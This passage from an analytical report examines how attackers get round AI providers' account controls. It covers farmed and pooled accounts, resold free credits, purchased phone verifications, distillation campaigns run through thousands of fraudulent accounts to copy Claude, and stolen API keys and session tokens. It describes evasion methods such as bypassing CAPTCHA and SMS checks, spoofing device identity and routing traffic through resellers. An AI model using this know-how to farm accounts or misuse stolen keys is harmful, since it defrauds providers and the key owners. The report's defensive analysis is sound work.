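Even a check that recognised repeat customers would be less effective against a large organisation. A marketing company or police unit can divide a project among employees who each have a genuine ID. If the Chinese operation did have hundreds of staff, as reported, it could have opened hundreds of accounts without using false documents.

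The ScopeCreep developer might also have switched to an open-weight model. The malware was not especially novel, so a weaker model might have been good enough for much of the work. Identity checks have more effect when a model provides dangerous help that a banned user can't easily get elsewhere.

OpenAI could reduce the burden on honest users by checking only suspicious sign-ups, such as those with temporary email addresses. But some people use these addresses to avoid spam or protect their privacy, and a malware developer could switch to an ordinary address.

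Recognising repeat customers also reduces their privacy. Someone may keep one account for work and another for questions about their health, with no intention of evading a ban. If the provider uses their passport to link the two, it gains a fuller record of their life than either account contained.

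## Farmed accounts and resold free credits

The ScopeCreep developer opened accounts one at a time for personal use. Account farming means creating them in bulk, usually by automation, for use or resale. It is often combined with free-tier abuse, which means using many accounts to collect more free usage, trials or promotional credits than a company intends to give one customer. When a new account comes with credit worth more than the account cost to open, the operator makes money by replacing a banned account, so a ban does little to deter them.

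### Two hacking groups and their supply of accounts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two hacking groups linked to China. The first, which Google calls UNC6201, tried to use a publicly available script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly handles the whole process, including the puzzle meant to keep out bots and the code sent by text message. Google didn't explain the cancellation, but cancelling a trial early usually stops the first charge while leaving the user some access. Google reported only an attempt, so the group may not have obtained any accounts this way.

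The second group, UNC5673, has targeted governments, mainly in South and Southeast Asia. It used software that pools accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The group can send every request to one address, and the software passes each request to one of the accounts. Google also observed tools that track how much usage a pool has left and tools that make each account appear to come from a different device.

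A pool of accounts protects its operator from losing all access when one account is closed. Suppose a group has 200 accounts spread across three providers, which together close 20 a day. The group loses a tenth of its capacity until it replaces them, which costs $10 a day at 50 cents each. If one provider closed all the group's accounts on its service, the accounts at the other two would still work.

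Pooling also spreads the evidence of a project across many accounts, as the ScopeCreep developer did by hand. If several people share the pool, each account contains a mix of their work, so a reviewer who opens one will struggle to tell who did what.

Pooled accounts may share the same servers, so detecting a pool could expose many accounts at once. Google suggests that AI providers look for network traffic associated with pooling software. Honest companies also send their employees' requests through a shared gateway, though, so this traffic justifies an investigation but doesn't prove abuse.

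### How resellers turn free credit into income

Okta, a company that sells login and identity products, investigated businesses that resell AI access. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reported discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. Some of these businesses use stolen accounts. Others create fake accounts to collect promotional credit, then charge customers to send requests through a pool of them.

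One such service sold access to Claude through the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS had begun giving new customers $100 in credit at sign-up, plus up to $100 more for trying certain services (AWS, 2025). The reseller told customers that it used accounts with this credit, and it charged them 5% to 15% of the official price. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and received an API key that worked only with the reseller's server.

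The reseller accidentally left a status page open to the public. Okta reported that the page listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta didn't explain how the reseller defined "active", and so few inactive users would be unusual. If each of the 872 used $50 worth of Claude a month, the service would need about 436 new $100 accounts every month.

Another reseller attributed its low prices to credits for start-up companies, which are far larger. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. A sample answer in the reseller's documentation contained an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud, but Okta found no such identifier when it tested the service, so the source of the reseller's access is uncertain.

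Okta also reported that an AI video company offering free trials received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses. Kirk wrote that this happened within one month. Okta's technical report dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, although the earlier year is probably a typing error. Each address averaged about 14 attempts a day if the period was one month, or about one every three days if it was three years. Okta did not report how many attempts produced a working account.

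Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a user's device, and says it has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. Okta sells passkey support, so it benefits if companies follow this advice. Their absence is also weak evidence that passkeys prevent sign-up fraud, because farmers have no reason to deal with passkeys while most services don't require them. A passkey can show that the same user has returned to an account, but not that the user has only one account.

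### How common free-tier abuse is

Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, according to Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*. A Stripe executive told Every, a technology publication, that people opening multiple accounts make up about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies that use Stripe. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives a higher figure from Stripe, one in six, but that is a share of attempted sign-ups and includes bad actors of every kind.

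Stripe also has a commercial interest, because it sells software that blocks these sign-ups. Better detection could account for some of the increase. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, had less reason to exaggerate. On 10 April 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped offering new free trials of Copilot Pro, its AI coding assistant, because of "a significant rise in abuse". Three days later it suspended existing trials. GitHub relies on trials to win customers, so it would be unlikely to do this over a minor problem.

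Free-tier abusers are easier to police than the rare, dangerous users in the Tumbler Ridge example because they are common. According to daily.dev's summary of Stripe's announcement, the detection software is 90% accurate. If this means that it catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 10% of honest customers, then out of 1,000 sign-ups, 70 of them abusive, it would flag 63 abusers and 93 honest people. About 40% of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example. The mistakes are also less serious if the company only withholds a trial and lets the person pay or use a smaller free version.

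According to the same summary, Stripe's software blocked over 550,000 trials at four AI businesses and saved them an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 per trial. A company could overlook a single loss of that size, but half a million of them are expensive.

### The price of a phone verification

Better independent evidence comes from a University of Cambridge index of the prices charged for verifying accounts by phone. Many websites text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes, so a customer can verify an account without owning the phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, analyses a year of data from the index they built.

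According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. They then chose vendors whose prices and stock were openly available and whose verifications were of similar quality. A program collects the prices for each combination of country and platform. The index averages them and gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. It covers more than 500 platforms, including AWS and OpenAI.

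These are advertised prices, so they don't show how many verifications people bought or whether the codes worked. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that when the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the gap came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers and cost vendors more to supply.

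Prices varied widely between countries in the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. These rules seem to make fake accounts more expensive even on websites that don't require ID. But a farmer can avoid the extra cost by buying a number from another country, unless the website requires a local one.

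Prices also varied by platform, with a verification costing about 8 cents on average for Meta, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number to other users, so someone who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. AI accounts don't show one, and the number's country doesn't change the model's answers, so farmers can use numbers from the cheapest country the provider accepts.

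### When farming pays

Anthropic has offered new API customers a one-time $5 credit for verifying a phone number. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reported that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect it. At the average US price of 26 cents per verification, they pay about 5 cents for each dollar of usage. Selling the $5 of usage at a 70% to 90% discount brings in $0.50 to $1.50.

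Failed verifications can reduce the farmer's margin. If only 21% of verifications work and the vendor doesn't refund failures, each success costs $1.24, and the farmer loses money at the deepest discounts. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says the company doesn't accept internet-based phone numbers, so farmers probably have to buy the more expensive kind. They also need email addresses, but DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) describes these as easy to get in bulk because the major email providers do little to prevent fraud.

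For a farmer who resells the credit, the earlier cost relation becomes:

**profit per account = credit used before a ban × resale price per dollar of credit − cost of the account**

In a hypothetical example, a farmer resells each dollar of credit for 20 cents. Each account costs the farmer 50 cents, including the verification, email address and software. A payment card that passes the provider's checks adds $2.

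| What the provider offers | Credit used | Resale income | Cost of account | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 immediately | $5 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $2 immediately | $2 | $0.40 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| $5 after a week, by which time the provider has closed 60% of farmed accounts | $2 on average | $0.40 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| $5 immediately, card required | $5 | $1.00 | $2.50 | −$1.50 |
| $100 immediately, card required | $100 | $20.00 | $2.50 | $17.50 |

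With the $5 offer, the farmer earns 50 cents on each account once its credit is used up. A ban costs the farmer at most 50 cents, and nothing if the credit is already gone. Cutting the credit to $2 makes farming unprofitable without any new check on customers.

A delay works only if the provider uses the time to find farmed accounts. That may be difficult, because until an account receives its credit, only its sign-up can look suspicious. The provider would have to rely on signals such as a shared device or a burst of registrations from one address.

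Requiring a card stops people from farming small credits but not large ones. At $100 per account, a farmer could spend up to $20 on each new identity and still break even. In August 2026, AWS required a valid payment method "to verify your identity and prevent abuse". After launching a new sign-up process in October, it stopped asking most new customers for a payment method but kept the $100 credit. AWS said it was also testing sign-up through an existing Google or GitHub login. An old, active login may be better evidence of an honest customer than a card is, but AWS hasn't published figures that would show whether farming has increased.

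These calculations apply to people who farm accounts for profit. A hacking group that wants accounts for its own use doesn't need to make money on them. For a group trying to break into a foreign ministry, $2.50 per account is trivial. Cutting free credit would force the group to pay for its usage, which might leave a payment trail, but it wouldn't make the accounts more expensive.

### Ordinary customers and attackers

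Many people who buy resold access want it for ordinary work. Anthropic does not serve China, and Qian describes a market there of professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who use resellers to reach Claude. University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a repost of a news report, says that Chinese users often complain of being suspended without warning. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, whose writer admits to being frustrated at having no legitimate access, argues that a price of one-tenth the official rate is reason enough for companies and individuals to use these services.

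Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the published code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where some models are unavailable. Because the team searched research code, its sample consists of researchers and can't show how many other customers are criminals, but it does show that a sizeable group of buyers had an innocent purpose.

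These buyers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, while what three resellers sold as the same model answered about 37% correctly. Of 24 reseller connections, 11 failed a test designed to identify the model behind them. Resellers can also read everything their customers send. Qian reports that Chinese developers claim some resellers make their real profit by selling this data, but could not verify how often this happens.

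Free credits are only one possible explanation for resellers' low prices. A reseller can also afford a 90% discount by secretly substituting a cheaper model, selling customers' data, or splitting one flat-rate subscription among several people, so ending free credits would remove only one source of cheap access.

Attackers can use the same public resellers, which often accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for a name. Qian points out that a terrorist could reach a model by the same route as a programmer in a blocked country. Anthropic has also reported a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and was used to copy Claude. Okta did not report what the 872 active users were doing, and there is no public estimate of what share of resellers' customers are attackers.

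Student discounts, local payment methods or service in more countries could draw ordinary customers back to official accounts, where the provider can see who they are. Attackers who want anonymity and spare accounts would have little reason to switch. But they would have fewer innocent users to hide among, and resellers would have less income to maintain their pools of accounts.

Okta notes that American companies withhold their models from China partly because of national security and concern about copying, so a provider can't treat demand there simply as lost sales. Still, these regional limits create customers for resellers. Okta thinks it highly probable that some of the sign-ups at the AI video company came from people in China getting around the restrictions. A system that treated all of those sign-ups as attacks would misjudge them.

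### What tighter limits cost honest users

GitHub's response to trial abuse in April 2026 affected everyone on a Copilot Pro trial. They could pay or move to the free version, which remained open. A week later, GitHub (2026) also paused new subscriptions to its student and individual paid plans, this time to protect service quality for existing customers. GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced the return of those plans in June but did not mention trials.

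Losing a free trial matters more to a student or a programmer in a poorer country than to someone who can afford a subscription, because the trial may have been their only way to use the better model. Sudden cuts to free allowances also break existing projects. In *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one participant complained that people discover a lower limit when their projects stop working. Another thought the remaining allowance was reasonable for normal use.

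A card requirement excludes people more completely. A quarter of adults in low- and middle-income economies have no financial account, according to the World Bank. The other 75% include people with mobile-money accounts, which may not come with a card that an American company accepts. The World Bank's *Data from the Global Findex 2025* reports that only 20% of adults in Arab countries outside Africa use their account with a card or phone.

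Phone checks exclude fewer people, since 86% of adults worldwide own a mobile phone. But LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary of World Bank data, notes that 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income economies have a SIM card in someone else's name. These owners can receive a code by text message but would fail a stricter check that compared the names on the account and the SIM. Anthropic's limit of three accounts per number is also more likely to affect families who share a phone.

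Refusing phone numbers from particular countries is a poor way to stop farming. To block the cheapest numbers, a provider would have to refuse British and American ones as well as Russian ones. Anthropic accepts only numbers from countries it serves, which stops an honest person elsewhere who has no foreign number, but a farmer can buy a British verification for about 10 cents.

### Matching the check to the credit

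A provider can avoid some of these costs by offering almost anyone a small free allowance and asking for more evidence before granting a large credit. In the example above, an account that costs 50 cents isn't worth farming for less than $2.50 of credit. An allowance that renews every month needs more care, because a farmed account that stays open for a year collects it twelve times.

Asking for a passport and selfie would be excessive for a $5 credit. Many honest people would reasonably refuse for so little, and the check might cost the provider a good part of the $5. An identity check makes more sense for a $100 credit, but only if the company compares each person with everyone who has already claimed. AWS limits its credit to people who have never had an account, but it can enforce that rule only against people it recognises.

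Start-up credits justify much closer scrutiny. At 20 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 credit would bring a reseller $20,000, enough to pay for a convincing website and a registered company. The provider can afford to have staff speak to the founders, check what the company does and release the credit in stages as the product develops. Honest start-ups already apply for these credits, so the extra work for them would be modest.

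Identity checks would also increase the demand for other people's identities. Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and pay people to pass verification in person. The provider may later refuse these people accounts of their own, or the police may connect their names with whatever the account's buyer did.

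## The 24,000 accounts used to copy Claude

Some of the resellers' customers are AI companies that want to copy the model they are paying for. Three Chinese companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It concluded that all three were collecting material to train their own models.

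### Why copying a model takes so many requests

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission, through accounts opened under false pretences.

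A lab that wants to copy a model sends it a large collection of problems, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to invent new problems or grade the weaker model's answers. The step-by-step reasoning behind an answer is especially useful for training, so many American developers hide it, and labs try to trick the models into writing it out.

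How capable a model trained on another model's outputs becomes depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion.

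A single account could hardly collect that much without reaching its usage limits or attracting attention, so a lab needs accounts in bulk.

### How resellers hid the traffic

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for what it calls national security reasons. A Chinese lab therefore can't sign up under its own name, whatever it wants Claude for.

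The labs used reseller proxies, which spread requests over accounts on Anthropic's own API and on other companies' cloud platforms. One of these proxies, the network mentioned earlier, ran its more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. CNAS found that one large reseller lists "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

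Using several platforms also hides the size of a campaign, because each company sees only part of it, perhaps too little to recognise it. AWS promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what a lab does there. A lab can also use a routing service, which gives app developers access to many companies' models through one connection. The routing service may present its own credentials to each model's host instead of the customer's.

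The unrelated customers also make the lab's requests harder to detect, because each account mixes those requests with the customers' ordinary work. Many of these customers are probably the students and programmers in blocked countries described earlier, who also lose access when Anthropic closes a pool.

### How Anthropic connected the accounts

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar, so a reviewer reading one conversation at a time would have had no reason to object. But Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

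Other evidence linked the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Anthropic also compared network addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Using thousands of accounts protects a lab from any single ban, but it also leaves more evidence, because coincidence is easier to rule out in a large group. Suppose one honest account in 1,000 sends a certain type of prompt, and a provider finds 500 accounts that share a few payment cards. If those accounts were otherwise ordinary, the provider would expect at most one to send such prompts. If 400 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had only two accounts, which gave OpenAI far less to compare.

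Like traffic from pooling software, this pattern doesn't prove abuse. An honest company might pay for 500 employees' accounts with one corporate card and give them all the same starting prompt.

To identify the labs, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

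MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch shows that MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases closely and could redirect a large campaign quickly. It would be weak evidence of misuse by itself, because many honest users also try a new model on its first day.

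### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the original three. It gave figures for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, made over 151 million of the exchanges between May and July. DeepSeek, whose share in February had been small, made over 12.1 million in 14 days.

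Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The labs differed greatly in how hard they worked each account:

| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
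| Zhipu's collection of Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi's campaign | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarding of customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

An account that made 6 or 13 requests a day would not attract attention, and a usage limit low enough to stop it would make Claude useless to honest customers. Even 860 a day, far more than most people would type, is normal for a business that has built Claude into its software. Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages.

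According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. An identity check on Moonshot's accounts would not have identified these customers.

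SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect customers' conversations for training.

Google's models have been copied on a similar scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 8 September that coordinated distillation campaigns now occur regularly, and that some have involved more than 100 million prompts covering text, images, audio and video (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The operators hid behind proxies, stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts. In February, the group had described a campaign of just over 100,000 prompts.

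### Doubts about the accusations

Outsiders can't fully check who ran the campaigns. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its conclusions and described some of the labs' methods, but it did not publish the account records or metadata behind those conclusions. Because several labs used the same resellers, linking an account to one lab doesn't show that every request on it came from that lab. Tracing requests to a company's researchers also doesn't show that its leaders approved them. Lambert thought a small team had probably carried out the DeepSeek exchanges reported in February without much of the company's training staff knowing.

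American security agencies support the main accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names StepFun and five companies that Anthropic had also accused, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Some of the agencies' information may have come from the AI companies, so the report may not be independent confirmation. It also wrongly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

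It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. Anthropic wrote that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Lambert disagreed in Interconnects, writing that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and that distillation was not a crucial factor even for the other labs. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse. The best models also learn from their own attempts at a problem, and another model's answers can't replace that practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

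According to the September figures, DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February, which weakens Lambert's point about its volume. The figures don't show how much the copied data improved DeepSeek's models. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without that data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

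CNAS argues that successful companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. Their effort is a good reason to think they expect a benefit, but it is little evidence of how large the benefit is. CNAS also exaggerates when it claims that even if the three labs had split the February tokens equally, each share would have exceeded a key training dataset for DeepSeek's R1 model "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large as that dataset, based on CNAS's own figures. DeepSeek's actual share was about 1% of the exchanges, which by Lambert's method comes to fewer tokens than the dataset contained.

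Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to stress the danger. It competes with these labs, and it used the February announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. These interests are a reason to treat its claims about the effect of the copying more cautiously than its counts of accounts and exchanges, though they don't make its evidence false.

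Critics can also point out that American AI companies built their models from other people's work. Their training data includes much of the public internet, and most of the people who wrote it never gave permission. Lambert notes that American academics and open-model developers also train on the outputs of models they don't own. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he warns that careless language about distillation could make a common research technique sound like a crime.

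These objections weaken the claim that learning from another company's model is wrong in itself, but the resellers' use of false identities and stolen payment cards would be fraud whatever the customer did with the answers.

### What companies and governments did

In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Start-up accounts can also come with the large free credits that resellers want. The extra checks also apply to honest students, researchers and founders, who may have less paperwork than an established company.

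Anthropic also says it tries to identify the organisation behind a suspicious group of accounts so that it can act against the whole group at once, before the operator can learn from the first few bans. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

Other defences make Claude's answers less useful for copying. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic had made copying less worthwhile without making accounts harder to obtain, but the other company's weaker safeguards limited the benefit.

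The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could hurt an honest customer more than a mistaken ban, because they may rely on slightly worse answers without realising, whereas they would notice a ban and could appeal.

The agencies also want AI developers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. According to CNAS, legal uncertainty slows this kind of cooperation. Companies worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts what they can disclose about their customers.

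CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, the digital fingerprints that OpenAI already uses to recognise forbidden files. If two companies recorded the same fingerprint for a suspicious prompt, they would learn they faced the same campaign without showing each other the text. A lab could defeat an ordinary hash by changing one word. A looser fingerprint would catch prompts with small changes, but it would also match more innocent ones. If companies acted on each other's warnings without checking them, one mistaken flag could lock an honest user out of several services.

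The US government became involved in April 2026, when the White House promised in a memorandum to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign organisations accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish them. CNAS warned that adding a company to the existing US export blacklist might not stop American firms from answering its API requests, because officials don't currently treat API access as a controlled export.

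### Hiring real people to sign up

Identity checks would work best against accounts with invented owners. A reseller with 5,000 made-up names can't produce 5,000 genuine passports and matching faces. If a provider demanded identification from the whole group at once, most of the fake accounts would fail, and an honest customer included by mistake could pass and keep using the service.

A well-funded lab could recruit real people instead. Agents in the resale market already pay people in poorer countries to pass checks in person, as Qian reported, though Anthropic has not accused any of these labs of using them. What recruitment would cost a lab depends on how much work each account does:

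**cost of accounts = (exchanges needed ÷ exchanges per account before a ban) × cost of one account**

Suppose a lab wants the 16 million exchanges reported in February and pays $60 for each account with a recruited owner. The middle row below roughly matches the February average of 670 exchanges per account.

| Exchanges per account before a ban | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6,700 | 2,400 | $140,000 |
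| 670 | 24,000 | $1.4 million |
| 67 | 240,000 | $14 million |

A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily afford $1.4 million. Lambert suggests that chips are so scarce that some labs have more money than they can spend on computing power, which would make them willing to pay well for access to someone else's model. In June, Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* gave another motive, a shortage of good training data, and argued that labs inside big technology companies needed distillation less because they could use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba three months later suggests that such labs still find distillation attractive.

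Finding the people might be harder than paying them. If the provider recognised everyone it had already checked, each replacement account would need a new person. Recruiting 240,000 people without anyone noticing would be very difficult, and keeping thousands in reserve would take far more work than registering invented names. But the lab would need that many only if the provider closed each account after 67 exchanges. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts averaged about 56 exchanges each over ten days, so even closing accounts that quickly would not have stopped most of that traffic.

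Verification could even help a lab if the provider trusted verified accounts more. A real person's account might then face fewer checks and last longer, lowering the cost of each exchange. The provider would still have to compare accounts with each other, including verified ones.

Checking passports is also a poor way to enforce Anthropic's regional restrictions, which depend on where customers are and who owns their company. A Chinese citizen studying in London could be a legitimate customer, and a lab in Beijing might be renting an account from a British citizen. Checking companies instead of individuals would help only if the provider could trace the companies' real owners, and MiniMax's shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax.

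Investigators can question a recruited person about who paid for the account, which they can't do with an invented name. This may be of little use if the person lives abroad and dealt only with an agent. SenseTime would not have needed recruits for the transcripts it bought, because other companies' apps and routing services had logged their users' conversations and sold them.

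## Stolen accounts and API keys

A thief can skip sign-up by using a paying customer's account or API key. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models that the thief uses at the customer's expense.

### Attacks that ran on customers' keys

In September 2026, Anthropic described hackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The hackers stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment-card details, with a web address that imitated the French police's.

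That hacker had searched for logins by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and scanning them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another of the group's attacks, a single token stolen from a developer led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

In the second case, a politically motivated French-speaking hacker worked alone for a month, using only stolen API keys. In spring 2026, the hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. The hacker also built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

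The hacktivist's software looked for API keys that companies had accidentally published, checked which ones worked and switched between them. This mixed the attacks with the companies' ordinary requests.

Anthropic banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates, added measures to detect them, and contacted the authorities, other companies and victims. It says it also disrupted the hacktivist's campaign. It did not explain how it noticed either operation or why one stolen key remained usable for three weeks.

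### Why a sign-up check does not help

If Anthropic had required a passport from every new customer, the owners of these keys could have passed the check because they were real customers. The thieves took the keys after sign-up, so they would not have had to show a passport.

Banning the account would stop the thief from using it, but it would also shut down whatever the owner had built with the model. A thief with more keys would switch to another key. Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage, since the owner can create a new one and keep the account. But malware on the owner's computer may copy the new key as well. Anthropic describes criminals who advertised discounted AI access to get people to install such malware, which kept collecting new logins after the victims had reset the old ones.

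Stolen access also misleads investigators, because the attacker's requests appear to come from the account's owner. Kirk warns that this makes it far harder to trace an attack to its source. Identity verification could make the owner look more guilty by giving the police an innocent person's name and passport. Investigators can still sometimes tell a thief from the owner, as Anthropic did in these cases. It published some of the network addresses and aliases the attackers had used.

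Criminals can also steal an account just after its owner passes an identity check. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking hacker had sent victims to fake verification pages connected to a real service. The victims completed a genuine check while the hacker captured their documents and the verified session.

Stricter sign-up checks could push attackers towards another company's model or towards stolen accounts, whose owners would then pay for the usage. The Russian-speaking hacker already switched automatically from their own API keys to victims' keys whenever they obtained any.

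### Logins copied from infected computers

Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other login data from a computer. Criminals sell this data in bulk and give some away to attract customers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one free sample, which appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The sample contained data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

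Okta looked for API keys and session tokens. A session token is a string that a website stores in the browser so the user doesn't have to log in on every visit. A thief who copies it may be able to enter the account without a password or a second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

| Provider | Login tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
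| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (a coding tool) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

OpenAI uses a different kind of login token, which Okta counted separately. The sample contained 2,937 of these, most from OpenAI. Okta also found 24 working API keys for four services, including OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, and the same login also opens Gmail and Google's other services. The Anthropic tokens, found on 7% of the machines, are clearer evidence of exposed AI accounts. Only 29% of the Anthropic tokens had not expired, compared with 94% of Google's. Even an unexpired token may fail if the provider has cancelled it or blocks the thief's connection.

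One free sample can't show how many AI accounts criminals hold worldwide. Sellers may keep their most valuable data for paying customers, in which case the sample understates the problem.

### What a doubled price can mean

Google found that the average price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, as Mitchell reported in September. It also saw a sharp rise in demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools.

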